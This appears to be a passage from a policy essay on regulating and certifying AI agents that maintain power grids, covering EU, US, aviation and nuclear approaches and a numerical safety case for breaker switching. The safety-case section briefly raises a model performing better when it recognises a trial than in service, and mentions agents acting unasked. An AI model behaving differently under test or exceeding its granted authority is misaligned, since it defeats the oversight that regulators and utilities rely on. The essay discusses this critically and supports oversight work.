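| Lowest | May act alone | May take limited actions alone |

The reasoning is that conventional machine learning can be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, while generative AI can give different answers to the same question. Repeatability makes testing and investigation easier, but it is a poor basis for deciding which systems may act alone, because a deterministic classifier with a blind spot will miss the same crack every time. Engineers can also make a language model far more repeatable by removing the randomness from how it picks words, but this wouldn't improve its judgement.

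One of the briefing's own fictional examples shows the weakness. A non-generative forecasting model overestimates how much power an electric car charging station can safely draw. An operator follows its advice, and the power line feeding the station disconnects. The model was of a permitted type, and a person made the final decision. The investigators in the example recommend checking such decisions against live measurements, which would help whether or not the AI was generative.

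### Aviation and nuclear regulators

Aviation regulators draw a more useful distinction, between models that have finished learning and models that continue to learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but excludes models that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration also separates "learned" from "learning" AI in its 2024 roadmap, and plans to start with lower-risk uses. A fixed model can still have blind spots, but examiners have tested the same version that is used in flight.

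Aviation certification also requires more evidence when a failure would do more harm. Software whose failure could bring down an aircraft must meet much stricter requirements than software that runs the cabin lights. Al-Refai and colleagues want a similar graded system for AI agents across power, robotics, computing and communications. They argue that these fields have the same gaps in assurance under different names, including a shortage of standard tests for trustworthiness and too little monitoring of agents while they run.

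In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications, which base the amount of scrutiny on the system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. On the grid, this approach would give the least scrutiny to a drone that photographs insulators and nearly the most to an agent that changes relay settings.

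Neither industry has a method that a grid regulator could copy unchanged. Aircraft software changes slowly and operates in conditions that engineers can describe in detail. A maintenance agent may encounter handwritten notes, unlabelled cabinets and equipment from the 1960s, and its supplier may replace the underlying model twice a year.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most direct attempt to regulate AI in infrastructure before it enters service. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems are legal if their suppliers meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

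These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the date for infrastructure to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a system complies if it meets the EU's official standards, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. That standard covers quality management, so it helps to certify a supplier's process but doesn't measure how many cracked insulators a model misses.

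According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), systems already in use on that date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A utility could therefore install a maintainer in November 2027 and put off compliance. How long the exemption lasted would depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change, which is likely to be disputed.

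#### Whether a maintainer is high-risk

Under the European Commission's draft guidance, published in May 2026, AI used in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it is intended as a safety component, serves one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and has an operator officially designated as a "critical entity". The same robot could therefore be high-risk at a large grid company and unregulated at a small one without that designation. The law firm McCann FitzGerald lists some of the draft's examples.

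| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Guarding the perimeter of electricity sites | Yes |
| Sensing pressure in a water system | Yes |
| Patrolling a heating plant with robots that can only detect problems | No |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | No |
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No |

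An inspection drone most resembles the patrol robot and the pipeline tool, so it would probably fall outside the category. But the draft also counts AI as a safety component if it detects maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure's physical integrity if left unaddressed, which fairly describes a drone looking for cracked insulators. There is a stronger case for classifying an agent that changes relay settings as high-risk, because it controls protective equipment. An agent that only schedules outages might be excluded as an organisational tool, even though two badly timed outages can leave a city without spare capacity.

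The hardest case is an agent that opens breakers for routine work. It protects nothing, so it might not qualify as a safety component on McCann FitzGerald's reading, which requires direct protection of the infrastructure. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a second route in the Commission's guidance, which would cover the agent because AI can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. This reading fits the danger much better, since a maintainer could disrupt the grid whether or not anyone intended it as a safety device. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the Commission's guidance isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, so the guidance can't settle the question.

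The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include two other points that would work well for maintainers. Under the draft, adding human approval wouldn't take a system out of the high-risk category, and linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose together would count as one system. A supplier therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a maintainer into one agent that inspects, one that plans and one that switches.

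#### Who checks

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own systems' compliance, with no outside body involved. A supplier writes the technical documentation, declares that the system complies and registers it. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines. The declaration is closer to a signed promise than to the certificate an aircraft needs, although the documentation would give investigators much more to work with after an outage than they have now.

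Robots fall under a different law, the EU's machinery regulation. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that imposes its technical requirements directly, so a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The EU's machinery rules must instead include the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and the reporting of serious incidents, according to a paper from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). As adopted in 2023, the machinery regulation was stricter than the AI Act in requiring an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning.

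This division makes sense for a robot's arm, which could crush a worker in a substation as easily as in a factory, but it is less suited to the robot's effect on the grid. Machinery examiners mostly look for harm to people near the machine, while the worst result of a wrong switching command may be a power cut in a town many miles away.

### American laws and bills

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is one of the few state laws aimed at AI that controls critical infrastructure. After deploying such a system, the deployer must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. No regulator has to approve the policy, so the law doesn't certify the system, though it could prompt a careless utility to think about the risks.

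California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires the companies that develop the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A regional blackout could reach that level, but a model that gradually left more relays with wrong settings might attract no attention under this law until a blackout occurred.

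*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the evaluating.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
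- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, was meant to set uniform national rules to prevent a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

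These bills would regulate the model, while a utility needs to know about one use of it. An evaluator who tests whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks provides information that every utility needs, but is unlikely to test whether the model recognises a polymer insulator in fog. Government approval could even do some harm if utilities mistook it for evidence that the model was ready to maintain a grid.

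The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might protect the grid more than the testing would. At present, a utility pays the penalty if its maintainer breaks a reliability standard. If a developer also had to pay when its model opened a breaker without being asked, it would have a strong reason to find such behaviour early. The effect would depend on whether courts treated customers who lost power as third parties and a misread work order as an unintended action. The government would gain emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

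### Who has authority over the supplier

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* notes that other sector regulators' rules, like NERC's standards, typically don't bind equipment suppliers. Neither NERC nor FERC can order an AI company to delay an update, hand over test results or correct a model that misses defects. Most other kinds of US infrastructure often have no federal or state regulator with binding authority.

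The EU has gone furthest in regulating suppliers directly. The AI Act puts most of its high-risk duties on whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name. The Commission can also demand information from makers of general-purpose models, and has been able to fine them since August 2026. If a Spanish utility's maintainer ran on an American model, the Commission could question both the company that sold the maintainer and the one that made the model. Its power over the model's maker concerns the model in general, but doesn't extend to checking the model's work at a particular substation.

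The White House already has considerable influence over the largest AI developers without a new law. Its AI task force, the SI Force, has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the current administration's approach. Companies may cooperate fully with this informal arrangement, but a utility can't rely on it for long because a later administration could drop it.

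For now, an American utility's best leverage over its supplier is the contract. A large utility could demand test results, fixed model versions and notice of changes. A rural cooperative with 20 substations probably couldn't, and would have to accept the supplier's standard terms or do without. Small utilities would have more bargaining power if they bought jointly, but that would also encourage them all to use the same model.

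### A safety case for one job

The case for certifying limited uses now is that a utility can restrict a job until the available evidence is enough. Suppose a utility wants an agent to open breakers for planned repairs at 500 substations, about 10,000 jobs a year. Its safety case might claim that a wrong command will get through less than once in 100 years, and rest on the following points:

1. The agent requests the wrong breaker in fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs. As evidence, it made no mistakes in 3,000 jobs where it wrote the requests but people did the switching.
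2. A separate gate, built from conventional software, lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong requests. As evidence, it blocked all 3,000 wrong requests that testers sent it.
3. Crews can reverse any command by hand within an hour, and practise doing so.
4. A change to the model, its instructions or the gate suspends the agent's permission until the utility has repeated the tests.

On these figures, the agent would make at most about ten wrong requests a year. The gate would miss one in 1,000 of them, so at most about one a century would get through. The utility could collect the evidence in about four months. If it instead observed the complete system, without testing the agent and the gate separately, it would need 3 million clean jobs, which would take 300 years.

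A shared cause of error could invalidate this calculation, as it can with duplicate equipment. If one in ten wrong requests came from an outdated drawing that the gate also used, about one a year would get through, 100 times the claimed rate. An assessor should therefore spend more time on where the gate gets its information than on the agent's test score.

Safety cases also have a mixed record. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are often wrong, and that wickedness isn't the main cause.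 A regulator can include the chance of such an error in its calculations. Suppose the breaker argument supports a rate of one wrong command in 100 years, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly mistaken and the true rate is one a year. The expected rate then doubles to about one in 50 years.

There are three sound objections to certifying a general-purpose model for every use: a certifier can't list the situations it will meet, read its reasoning from its parameters or be sure that it behaves the same way in service as in a test. Sceptics conclude that nobody can certify such a model at all, but the objections have much less force against the breaker case, which assumes that the agent will sometimes be wrong and limits the consequences. They still apply to the agent's measured error rate, because a model that recognised the trial could perform better in it than it would later. The utility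 should therefore keep checking a sample of requests after the trial ends.

Certifying only narrow, specialised models would avoid some of these problems, but it might lead to worse maintenance. A general-purpose model may be able to interpret a technician's note about an unusual repair that a specialised model would not use. Banning general-purpose models could also lead staff to consult one informally and enter its answer as their own, without any assessor knowing. It seems better to let a utility use a general-purpose model as an unproven component, and to certify the job it does, the limits on it and the fallback if it fails.

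This approach works only if the limits hold as people come to trust the system. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* tells a fictional story in which grid operators find their AI tools so fast and accurate that they eventually let the tools control breakers. Under a safety case, each extension of the agent's authority would need its own evidence. Five years of faultless breaker requests would support letting the agent make similar requests at more substations, but would provide almost no evidence that it can safely change relay settings.
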